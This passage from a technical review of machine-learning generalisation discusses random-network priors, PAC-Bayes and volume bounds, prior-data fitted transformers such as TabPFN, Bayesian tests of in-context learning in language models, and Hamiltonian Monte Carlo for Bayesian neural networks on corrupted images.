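| Digits | 300 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 13.4 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 87.7 | 12.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 32.5 | 57.9 | 25.4 |
| Clothing | 300 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 13.7 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 8.7 |

The prior accounts for much of the accuracy, since random networks that fit 600 digits classify 75 per cent of new ones correctly. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They think this explains why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with few examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets, found that typical networks with a low training loss often did as well as carefully tuned SGD.

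I am less sure that the advantage shrinks in general. The gap narrows partly because both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. Gradient descent made 60 per cent as many errors as the random networks after training on 30 digits and 49 per cent as many after 600, so its relative advantage grew. On clothing the ratio rose from 62 to 74 per cent, which supports the researchers' conclusion. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this study as support for the claim that random search generalises well. It does compared with chance, but gradient descent did better in all 18 combinations of design, data and training set size.

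The table also doesn't show how well a Bayesian learner would do, because it averages the predictions of many networks instead of using one. In the single-unit example, a random unit that fits the data copies the first input 71 per cent of the time, but a majority vote among many such units almost always does. Gradient descent's advantage may come partly from reaching a solution whose answers are closer to the majority vote than to those of a typical network that fits the data.

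How well guess-and-check works also depends on the network's width and depth. Alexander and colleagues study networks that multiply matrices together to recover a table of numbers from too few measurements. Suppose the first row of a table is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 2. If the rows are multiples of each other, the missing number is 4. In a random network with two very wide layers, each number in the table is a sum of many small terms, and the four numbers are nearly independent, so knowing three of them barely helps to predict the fourth. The researchers prove that guess-and-check gets worse as such networks get wider, until it does no better than picking a random network without checking it against the data. Greater depth helps because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, which makes the rows nearly multiples of each other. The researchers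 prove that, with suitable scaling, guess-and-check improves with depth until its predictions are perfect.

Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well in the wide networks, so it must supply a preference there that the prior lacks. In the image experiments, it must account for the remaining difference in accuracy. In any network of practical size, we need the optimiser to find a solution at all, because guessing weights at random would never finish.

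### Small networks inside large ones

Random weights favour simple functions partly because a large network can compute the same function as a small one in a huge number of ways. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space.

Suppose a layer has ten units, each with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a function needs all ten units, with particular values for all 1,010 weights, its probability is 3⁻¹⁰¹⁰. A function that needs only two units fixes their 202 weights. Each of the other eight units must have an outgoing weight of 0, but its 100 incoming weights can be anything. The function's probability is therefore 3⁻²¹⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁰), which is 3⁸⁰⁰ times as large. Counting rearrangements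 of the units raises both probabilities, but by far less than this factor.

A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is hopeless for anyone who wants to train by guessing, but it is enough for a good guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound in which P(U) is the share of random networks that fit all m training examples. For problems with two classes and no noise, the average true risk ε of the networks that fit satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

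−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With P(U) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the networks that fit have a true risk of at most 2.4 per cent on average. Random labels would give an average P(U) of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, for which the formula gives a limit of about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. P(U) is the marginal likelihood, which we used earlier to choose between kernels for the carbon dioxide record.

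A small network can encode a small logic circuit, but narrow networks are not the same as short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether weight space favours all short programs, or what this would mean for training in practice.

### A bound for inputs from any source

The bound with P(U) assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a bound without this assumption, giving the example of a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors that then has to classify animals indoors.

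In Bushnaq's setting, an exact Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of possible weight settings, though other priors work too. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order and from any source. For each input, the learner gives a probability for a yes-or-no label, then sees the label and updates. The same probabilistic rule produces each label from its input, even when the source of the inputs changes.

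Now choose any weight setting w\* and any tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the box in which a network's log probabilities (in base 2) differ from those of w\* by at most ε on every possible input. After N inputs,

expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w\* + log₂(1/V) + Nε

This is the bound for mixtures from Solomonoff induction, with a volume in place of a predictor's weight. The networks in the region around w\* make up a share V of the prior, and each assigns the observed labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* does. The learner therefore assigns the labels at least V × 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* does, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

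Suppose a network has a million weights but behaves almost exactly like w\* whenever 100 particular weights each lie within a window one thousandth as wide as their range. V is then 10⁻³⁰⁰, which adds 997 bits to the bound, and the other 999,900 weights add nothing. If ε is 0.001, a sequence of 100,000 photographs adds another 100 bits. So a function that takes up a large volume has a good guarantee even under distribution shift, provided it also predicts well on the new inputs.

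Like the bound for mixtures, Bushnaq's bound limits only the total loss, most of which could fall on the first inputs after a shift. Suppose two kinds of network fit the outdoor photographs equally well. One kind classifies by the background and has V = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the other classifies by the animal and has V = 2⁻³⁰⁰. After any number of outdoor photographs, the learner still gives the first kind 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight. If the first kind gives the correct label of each indoor photograph a probability of 1/1024, while the second gives it nearly 1, each indoor photograph reduces this ratio by a factor of about 1,024. The learner is confidently wrong about some 20 photographs before the second kind's weight catches up, and it loses about 200 bits on them. The bound permits this because it allows a loss of 300 bits for the second kind.

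The learner can update its predictions only because it sees the correct indoor labels, so the bound doesn't cover a network that we train, freeze and then use in a new setting. The bound also doesn't show that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner, or guarantee that V is large for any function that classifies indoor animals well. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V in practice. Requiring networks to agree on every possible input makes V small, though we can leave out inputs that we are sure will never occur.

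He also asks how closely a prior over weights resembles a prior over programs. Because a universal computer can simulate a network, he expects Bayesian prediction with programs to do almost as well as Bayesian learning on the network, with a small loss from having to describe the network's design. He doubts that the reverse holds in general, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. He has tried to prove the reverse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but has not yet succeeded.

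### Why should simple functions be right?

Both bounds depend on how much of the prior a function or a set of functions has, and neither involves simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in explanations based on simplicity. The classical theory derives its guarantees from the low capacity of a whole class of functions. Proponents of the newer accounts start from a property of a single function, such as a short description or a small norm, call it simplicity, and say that a preference for it leads to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this last step, and they think it seems convincing mainly because the word "simplicity" recalls Occam's razor.

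The prior of a random network depends on choices such as how the inputs are coded, just as simplicity in Solomonoff induction depends on the language of description. If we code the inputs of the single unit as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the share of fitting units that copy the first input falls from 71 to 57 per cent, although the task is the same. A complete justification must explain why simplicity under a particular coding should help.

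Bounds based on description length don't close the gap, because they are useful only if functions with short descriptions fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this an assumption about the learning problem, and the argument from measured priors relies on it too. Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that random networks favour simple functions, but to conclude that networks generalise in practice, they also had to assume that many real problems have highly structured solutions. Their measurements don't support this assumption, and their network did badly on complex targets.

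Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the preference and endorse none of them. One is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that we can't ultimately justify this principle but argues that we need some principle of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. If we used the success of machine learning as evidence for the claim, we could not also use the claim to explain that success.

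Another answer is that people make the data simple when they collect, sort and standardise them. This process only has to leave patterns that a learner can find by trying a very large number of them, and nobody has to put them in by hand. This may explain some of the success on curated sets of photographs, but it is less plausible for text from the internet, where people do little more than gather what others have written.

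The remaining answer is that the preference suits some kinds of data and not others, as Batterman and Woodward argue for photographs. I think this fits the evidence best, but it means giving up a general principle. We would have to study each domain separately, and in some of them the useful preference might not be for simplicity.

Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, replace simplicity with accessibility and rely on their theorem that no realistic rival can achieve a much lower total log loss. The simplicity accounts lack such a general result, but the theorem compares methods without explaining why any of them is accurate. It also concerns an ideal predictor, so it supports networks only to the extent that they share that predictor's inductive bias.

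The evidence that networks have a universal prior is partial. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, as well as work by Jacot (2026) on ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Under certain assumptions, a particular norm of a ResNet's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. But nobody yet knows whether ordinary training keeps this norm small. Some networks clearly don't have a universal prior, since the single unit can never learn "on when the inputs differ".

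## Transformers trained on examples drawn from a known prior

Researchers could only estimate the prior of the random networks in the last section by sampling, but we can also choose a prior first and then train a network to make the predictions that follow from it. Each training example is a whole data set generated by a pattern drawn from the prior, with one value hidden for the network to predict. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts its predictions to each new data set it receives as input. This is called in-context learning. Because we know the prior, we can often calculate the correct Bayesian prediction and measure how far the network's prediction is from it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) calls such a model a prior-data fitted network, or PFN.

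### Why the best output is the posterior predictive

In each training step, a program draws a pattern t from the prior and uses it to generate a data set D and one further input x with its output y. The network takes D and x as input and gives each possible output a probability q. Its loss is −log q(y), the same log loss as for the bit sequences. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly. Training repeats this step many times, drawing a new pattern each time.

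Consider all the training cases that share the same D and x. The network must give the same answer in all of them, but the hidden y varies, because many patterns can produce the same D. If p(y) is the share of these cases in which the hidden value is y, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The network therefore minimises its loss by outputting p(y), the probability of y given D and x. By the rules of probability, this is

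p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) × p(t | D)

where the sum runs over all patterns t. This is the posterior predictive. The network can reach it without ever seeing a pattern or representing a posterior, since training scores only its predictions.

Suppose each pattern is a coin, and its probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Of 42 million such coins, about 7 million will land heads on all of their first five tosses, and about 6 million of those will land heads again on the sixth. After five heads, the best probability to output for heads is therefore 6/7, or 0.857, which gives an average loss of 0.59 bits. An output of 0.99 would give an average loss of 0.96 bits, because tails still comes up in one case out of seven.

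If the training coins instead come in two equally common kinds, with probabilities of heads of 0.3 and 0.7, a coin that lands heads five times in a row has a 98.6 per cent probability of being the second kind. The best output is then 0.986 × 0.7 + 0.014 × 0.3, or 0.694. More heads bring the output closer to 0.7 but never above it, even if the coin has heads on both sides. The five heads and the loss are the same in both cases, so the difference between 0.857 and 0.694 comes entirely from the coins used in training.

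The derivation describes only the optimum. To reach it, the network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, and training must find the right weights. The derivation also doesn't cover data that the prior can't produce. Such data never occur in training, so the training loss doesn't constrain the network's output on them, just as it didn't for the impossible opening bbaab in the tests of rule extrapolation.

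### From Gaussian processes to tables

Müller and colleagues used a transformer that ignores the order of the examples. To predict continuous values, it divides their range into bins that are equally likely under the prior and gives each bin a probability. On data from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, its means and confidence bands were almost identical to the exact ones for data sets of up to 2,000 examples. The match improved as the transformer trained on more data sets.

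The method is more useful when there is no exact formula. The carbon dioxide forecasts used the shortcut of a single best length scale. A PFN can learn to average over all plausible length scales if the training program draws a new one for each data set. Müller and colleagues found that this PFN came closer to the correct predictions than either the shortcut or a standard sampling method, and was more than 200 times faster than both. The comparison leaves out the training time, but training is needed only once for each prior. All the inputs lay in the unit cube, so the experiment didn't test forecasts outside it.

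TabPFN applies the idea to tables, where each row is a case and the model predicts one column. The first version handled only classification. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version, published in *Nature* in 2025, extended the method to 10,000 rows and to tables with missing values and outliers. It was the first pretrained model for tables to outperform carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Such trees had been the default method for this kind of data for decades. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The newest version is *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026).

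These benchmarks test whether the prior suits real tables, but they don't show how accurately the network computes the posterior. A network could approximate the posterior badly and still predict well, or compute it perfectly from a poor prior. According to *TabPFN-2.5*, further training on real data improved that model's predictions, so the original training left out something useful about real tables.

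### Predictions that the posterior explains

In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained small transformers on priors over finite sets of functions, for which they could compute the exact posterior. They trained one network only on step functions, which jump once from one level to another. Given points from a sloping line, it predicted a smooth rise. None of its training functions were smooth, but many step functions with jumps at different places fit the points about equally well, and their average is smooth.

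Another network was trained on sine curves that all had the same wavelength. Given data from a sine with a different wavelength, it predicted a nearly flat line, because many positions of the wave remained plausible and the average of many shifted sines is flat. A third network, trained on a mixture of level sines and sloping straight lines, could follow a slightly sloped sine. The exact posterior mean also combines function classes this way, although earlier work had suggested that transformers couldn't. In all three cases, someone who knew only the prior could have predicted the network's behaviour.

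However, the posterior doesn't use every combination that would fit the data. Suppose the prior contains steps up and steps down, and the data rise and then fall again, forming a bump. Averaging one upward step and one downward step gives a bump. But each step alone fits part of the data very badly, so both get almost no weight, and the posterior's prediction is much too flat. More data make this worse by reducing both weights further.

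A wrong prior can also make predictions worse as evidence accumulates. Müller and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. If both start with equal weight, the first prediction is 0.45. After five heads and five tails it is 0.498, but after 50 heads and 50 tails it is 0.5996, because 0.6 fits the data better than 0.3 and now has nearly all the weight. The same happened with the sloped sine, where the posterior mean drifted away from the data as more points arrived. The network did not follow the posterior and kept predicting a sloped sine, so its imperfect inference gave the better answer.

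### Where the architecture intrudes

The coin example shows a failure of the PFN itself. Müller and colleagues trained one on coins with biases of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, then showed it only heads. The exact prediction is 0.66 after one head and 0.85 after five, but the network's prediction stayed the same however many heads it saw. An attention layer takes a weighted average of its inputs, and the average of five identical items equals the average of one. A transformer that ignores order therefore can't count repeated examples. Further training on the same prior wouldn't help, because the design can't represent the correct prediction.

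Rare data cause a milder failure. The PFN trained on the prior of upward and downward steps matched the posterior on likely data sets. As the data sets became less likely, its predictions began to follow the nearest example instead. These data sets all had positive probability, so the posterior was still well defined, but similar ones had hardly ever occurred in training.

A network's output for inputs that never occur in training depends on its random initialization. The researchers trained 100 small ReLU networks on only two inputs, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. All of them learned both labels but disagreed widely about the points in between. Adding a little random noise to the inputs during training made the networks agree much better, since intermediate inputs now occurred and had correct answers. This suggests that a practical way to handle extrapolation is to widen the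 training distribution until it includes the cases of interest, though this works only if somebody knows the right answers for those cases.

### How many training tasks are enough?

So far the training program could draw as many new patterns as it needed. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited it to a fixed list of tasks. In each task, the output is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. They drew M sets of weights from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on 128 million sequences generated from those M tasks, and tested it on the same tasks and on new ones.

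They compared the transformer with two Bayesian learners. The first assigns probability only to the M tasks on the list. The second is ridge regression, which predicts the posterior mean under the normal distribution from which the tasks came. To see how the two differ, suppose that each task is a single slope, the list contains only −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true slope is 0.5. After four observations at x = 1 that all equal 0.5, the first learner assigns practically all its probability to a slope of 1, so it predicts 4 at x = 4. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.47 and predicts about 1.9, close to the true value of 2.

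With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the list learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same list made the transformer more like the list learner, as expected. Above it, more training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though it had already seen each task thousands of times and the list learner has a lower training loss. At the threshold, the transformer predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression, while the list learner still did much worse.

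The paper calls this behaviour non-Bayesian. That is right if the prior must be the list of training tasks, but ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. Using the list as the prior would have given a lower training loss, so something else in the network or its training must have extended the prior to tasks between those on the list. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in the smaller of the two networks tested, so a limited ability to memorise may be part of the explanation. It isn't the whole explanation, because the transformer also outperformed a learner that used the list with its tasks blurred by the best possible amount.

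Ebtekar and colleagues showed that this kind of initial preference is necessary when they counted the possible series of problems. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same normal distribution as the training list, so the transformer generalised only in-distribution at the level of tasks. The experiment did not test whether it could learn a quadratic function from its context.

### Measuring the distance from exact inference

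Later work measures more precisely how closely transformers match exact posteriors. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a transformer could approximate the Bayesian predictor for regression tasks drawn from a mixture of groups, but that this got harder with more inputs and more groups. *Universal priors* (2026) tested problems in which the prior must itself be inferred from the data. With two, five or ten candidate priors, the exact answer is easy to compute, and the trained transformer came very close to it.

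*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared four network designs on tasks with too many possible patterns to memorise. In the first task, a random rule matches each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and the network is given some of the pairs. After 12 pairs, eight possible partners remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, or three bits of uncertainty. In the second, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and affects which symbol appears. The network is given the probabilities but must infer the state. In the third, the network is given pairs of cues and targets and must recall the target for a particular cue. The errors in the table are average differences between the network's uncertainty and the correct uncertainty.

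| Design | Matching symbols: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference requires up to three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving stored items by content. They credit transformers with all three, Mamba with the first two, LSTMs with only the first and perceptrons with none. The LSTM's results support this division fairly well, because it matched the exact answer on the first task and failed completely on the other two. The evidence for separating transformers from Mamba is weaker. Mamba did better on hidden states, and its score of 97.8 per cent on recall is little evidence that it lacks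 the ability. A different transformer, tuned for the hidden-state task, had an error of only 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the transformer error in the table. Small differences between designs may therefore reflect tuning.

The tuned transformer also extrapolated to longer sequences. It had trained on sequences with 20 predictions, and its error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences with 50, with no jump after the twentieth. A version without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on sequences with 50 predictions. Both networks came about equally close to the Bayesian predictions at the training length, so a close match at that length doesn't show that a network has learned a procedure that works for any length.

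### Choosing between kinds of rule

The puzzle of the three values had different answers for a shift cipher and a shuffled pack of cards, and a Bayesian learner may not know which it faces. If it gives half its prior probability to the 19 shifts and half to all the ways of shuffling 19 cards, the three observations favour a shift by 18 × 17, or 306, to 1. The learner then gives a 99.7 per cent probability that input 0 maps to 0.

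Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained transformers on this kind of choice with 16 symbols. The symbols were either ordinary numbers, arbitrary labels with fixed meanings, or labels whose meanings changed in every sequence. In the last case, a header at the start of each sequence gave the order of the labels. They also tested pairings, in which symbols swap places in pairs, so if A leads to B, B leads to A. The table gives the errors in bits for the choice between each structured rule and an arbitrary shuffle.

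| Structured rule | Numbers | Fixed labels | Labels that change every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.12 | 0.009 | 1.28 |
| Pairing | 0.011 | not reported | 0.009 |

A network with 316 million weights, over 100 times as many as the original, still had an error of 1.17 bits on shifts with changing labels. In principle, it could have used the header to translate the labels and then applied the arithmetic it would use for numbers. One network learned the translation perfectly as a separate task, but another that had to translate and add was right only 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Pairings need no translation, since the network only has to check whether an earlier pair is repeated in reverse.

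Renaming the symbols makes no difference to an exact Bayesian learner that knows the new names, and the loss function keeps the same optimum, so the failure must come from the network or its training. A transformer could also distinguish pairings from cycles of three symbols. Neither of these sets contains the other, so a general preference for small sets of rules does not fully explain the successes. Dalal and colleagues show that training can produce accurate inference over kinds of rule, but that two problems with equivalent posteriors can differ greatly in how easily a network learns them.

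### Random programs and invented languages

Training a PFN requires only the ability to sample from the prior. Nobody can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's prior, but we can sample sequences from it by running random programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on such sequences and reported that they can learn universal prediction strategies. In practice, the trainer has to stop programs that run too long, so an optimally trained network would give the posterior predictive distribution of a time-limited version of the prior.

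The samples also cover the prior unevenly. A particular 100-bit program comes up once in about 10³⁰ draws, so it will almost certainly never occur in training. If the data came from that program, a Solomonoff predictor would lose at most about 100 bits before learning the pattern. The network has no such guarantee, and its predictions depend on how it generalises from the shorter programs it has seen. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a successor paper from October 2026, examines robustness.

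McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, put the prior in a network's starting weights instead. They drew many artificial languages from a prior and adjusted the starting weights until the network could learn each language with a short period of ordinary training. The network could then learn new formal patterns from few examples, as a Bayesian model can. It also learned parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences, which are too complex for most Bayesian models. Unlike a PFN, the network learns a new language by gradient descent, which changes its weights.

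### Language models as Bayesian learners

A language model trains on the same log loss, with text in place of generated data sets. It minimizes this loss by predicting each token, or piece of text, with its true probability given everything before it. If each document comes from a hidden topic or intention, this probability is an average of the predictions under each possible topic, weighted by how well that topic explains the text so far. Xie and colleagues proposed this interpretation in *An explanation of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference* (2022). They trained transformers on artificial text from a mixture of hidden-state models, and argued that examples in a prompt help a model identify a concept it learned in pretraining.

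Nobody can write down the prior over documents, so we can't compare a language model with an exact posterior as we can a PFN. Calling the model Bayesian says little on its own, because every sequential predictor has some prior over sequences. The claim can be tested on exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. A Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, which means its prediction for the next observation equals its average prediction for any later one.

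After five heads, the learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 6/7. Suppose it now makes up the sixth toss by drawing from its own prediction. With probability 6/7 the made-up toss is heads, and its next prediction is 7/8. With probability 1/7 it is tails, and the next prediction is 6/8. The average is

6/7 × 7/8 + 1/7 × 6/8 = 6/7

so inventing a toss has not changed its opinion on average. If the learner instead moved to 0.95 after a made-up head and 0.75 after a made-up tail, the average would be 0.92. It would have become more confident in heads without any new evidence.

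The contrary rule from the section on bit sequences, which expects whichever bit has been rarer, fails the martingale test. After two zeros, it gives the next bit a 0.25 probability of being zero, but the bit after that an average probability of 0.35. It still follows Bayes' rule exactly, but its prior treats order as informative. Failing the test therefore rules out Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, but not all Bayesian inference. Passing doesn't prove that a model does Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, because the martingale property is weaker than exchangeability.

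### Violations and what they cost

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 tosses of a simulated coin and then continued the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. All the tested models except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property on 100 numbers from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses written in words.

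The researchers also checked whether uncertainty shrank as the models received more data. It shrank more slowly than it should for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This matters when people use a model to fill in missing data. In the researchers' example, a company halfway through a drug trial uses a model to simulate the remaining patients, and the predicted outcome can depend on the order in which the model generates them.

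The violations are convincing evidence against exact inference for exchangeable data. They are weaker evidence about language models in general, which were mostly trained on text in which order matters. A model that assigns some probability to a trend in a row of digits should fail the test even if it follows Bayes' rule. That probability should be small after 50 or 100 observations without a trend, so this is unlikely to explain every violation. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may account for some of GPT-4's deviations, as Falck and colleagues suggest. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

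In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the exact test and measure how much this failure adds to their log loss. Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.8, and a model predicts 0.7 when it reads the tosses in one order and 0.9 in another. Its average extra loss is about 0.05 bits per prediction. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.8, which removes the extra loss. The researchers prove that the extra loss always splits into a part that averaging removes and a part that remains. In a network they trained from scratch, they traced this order sensitivity to the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. Müller and colleagues left this signal out of their PFN, which made it insensitive to order but also unable to count heads.

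After 256 observations, two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction than a Bayesian learner on coin tosses, and about twice as much on sequences drawn from four symbols. These scores are for the models' predictions mixed with 1 per cent uniform guessing. The gaps are small, but larger than the 0.003 or so bits per toss that the Bayesian learner itself loses at that point from not knowing the coin's bias. After so many tosses, predicting the observed frequency would also be nearly Bayesian, so the results for short sequences are more informative. On those, the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency, which gives a symbol that hasn't appeared yet a probability of zero.

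Chlon and colleagues show that a model can violate the martingale property and still predict the next observation well. The problem with the invented patients remains. An extra loss of 0.02 bits hardly affects one prediction, but it could add up to two bits over 100 invented observations if it stayed constant. The loss per observation could also grow, because each invented value becomes part of the data for the next prediction.

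## Bayesian image classifiers on corrupted pictures

If a Bayesian prior explains how a network extrapolates, we might expect more exact inference to give better extrapolation. To test this, researchers can replace an ordinary image classifier's training with inference as exact as their computers allow, then show it pictures unlike those it learned from.

A Bayesian neural network has the same layers as an ordinary one, plus a prior over its weights. The usual prior makes each weight an independent normal variable with mean zero. The network's prediction is again the posterior predictive, an average over all settings of the weights. This average has no formula, so in practice we draw many settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

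Ordinary training with weight decay can use the same prior, because its penalty corresponds to a normal prior, as with Wilson's polynomials. Training then leads to the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, at least locally. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained this way from different random starts.

### Sampling the posterior with a sliding particle

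Guess-and-check also draws exact samples from a posterior, but it would take far too long for a network of practical size. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead moves from one good setting of the weights to another. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that samplers of this family need only a function proportional to the posterior. Prior times likelihood is such a function and is easy to compute for any one setting. The sampler therefore doesn't need the total over all settings, which is the hard part of Bayes' rule to compute.

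The sampler treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and valleys where prior times likelihood is high. The particle gets a push of random strength and direction, then slides without friction for a fixed time. The computer follows it in small steps and calculates the slope of the landscape at each one. With infinitely small steps, the particle's total energy would stay constant, so the sampler uses any change in energy to decide whether to accept the new position or stay at the old one. The chosen position becomes the next sample, and the particle gets a new push. In the long run, the share of samples in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

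The method requires a lot of computation because the slope depends on every training example. Other samplers need less because they estimate the slope from a small batch, but *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that researchers commonly call HMC the "gold standard" for these networks.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues applied HMC to a 20-layer convolutional network and 40,960 training pictures from CIFAR-10. They used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all the training pictures. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Together, the chains made about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.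 The researchers intended HMC as a way to study the posterior, not as a practical method.

### Results on clean and corrupted pictures

The researchers tested the network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and on CIFAR-10-C, which alters the test pictures with noise, blur, fog, pixelation and other effects. They used 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The table gives percentages. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is a sampler that takes little compute and works by adding random noise to gradient descent on small batches.

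| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Same answer as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 86.0 (one chain against the other two) |
| Ordinary training | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

HMC is the most accurate of these methods on clean pictures but, on average, no better than a single ordinary network on corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated pictures, whose contents people can still recognise, HMC was right 44 per cent of the time and the ordinary network 69 per cent. On corrupted pictures, two refined versions of SGLD agreed with HMC more often than SGLD did but were less accurate than SGLD, at 76.4 and 73.4 per cent.

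On clean pictures, the choice of prior made little difference. Izmailov and colleagues tried a wide range of variances for the normal prior, and every version beat ordinary training. They also explained why Wenzel and colleagues had found that Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones unless the posterior was artificially sharpened. When they switched off data augmentation, which does not fit easily into a Bayesian likelihood, sharpening no longer helped on CIFAR-10.

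No finite run can prove that a sampler has covered the whole posterior. The chains' predictions agreed well on most clean pictures, but *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 per cent on some corruptions. One of the three chains was less robust than the others on every corruption examined. The exact posterior might therefore do somewhat better or worse than 70.9 per cent, so this average alone is not enough evidence against exact inference.

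### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Some pixels near the edge are black, with the value 0, in every training picture. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a "dead" pixel contributes nothing whatever its weight is. If v is the weight of a dead pixel and u stands for all the other weights, the likelihood of the training data D depends only on u, and Bayes' rule gives

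p(u, v | D) = [p(D | u) p(u) / p(D)] × p(v)

The posterior for v is therefore the same as its prior, however many digits the network has seen.

Suppose the weights on dead pixels have standard normal priors and a corruption sets 100 of these pixels to 1. In each sampled network, this adds 100 independent standard normal numbers to the unit's input. Their sum has a variance of 100, and so a standard deviation of 10, which can easily exceed the digit's contribution. (The MNIST experiments used a prior variance of 1/100, for which the standard deviation would be 1.) The data don't affect these weights in ordinary training either, but weight decay shrinks them towards zero, so the lit pixels add almost nothing.

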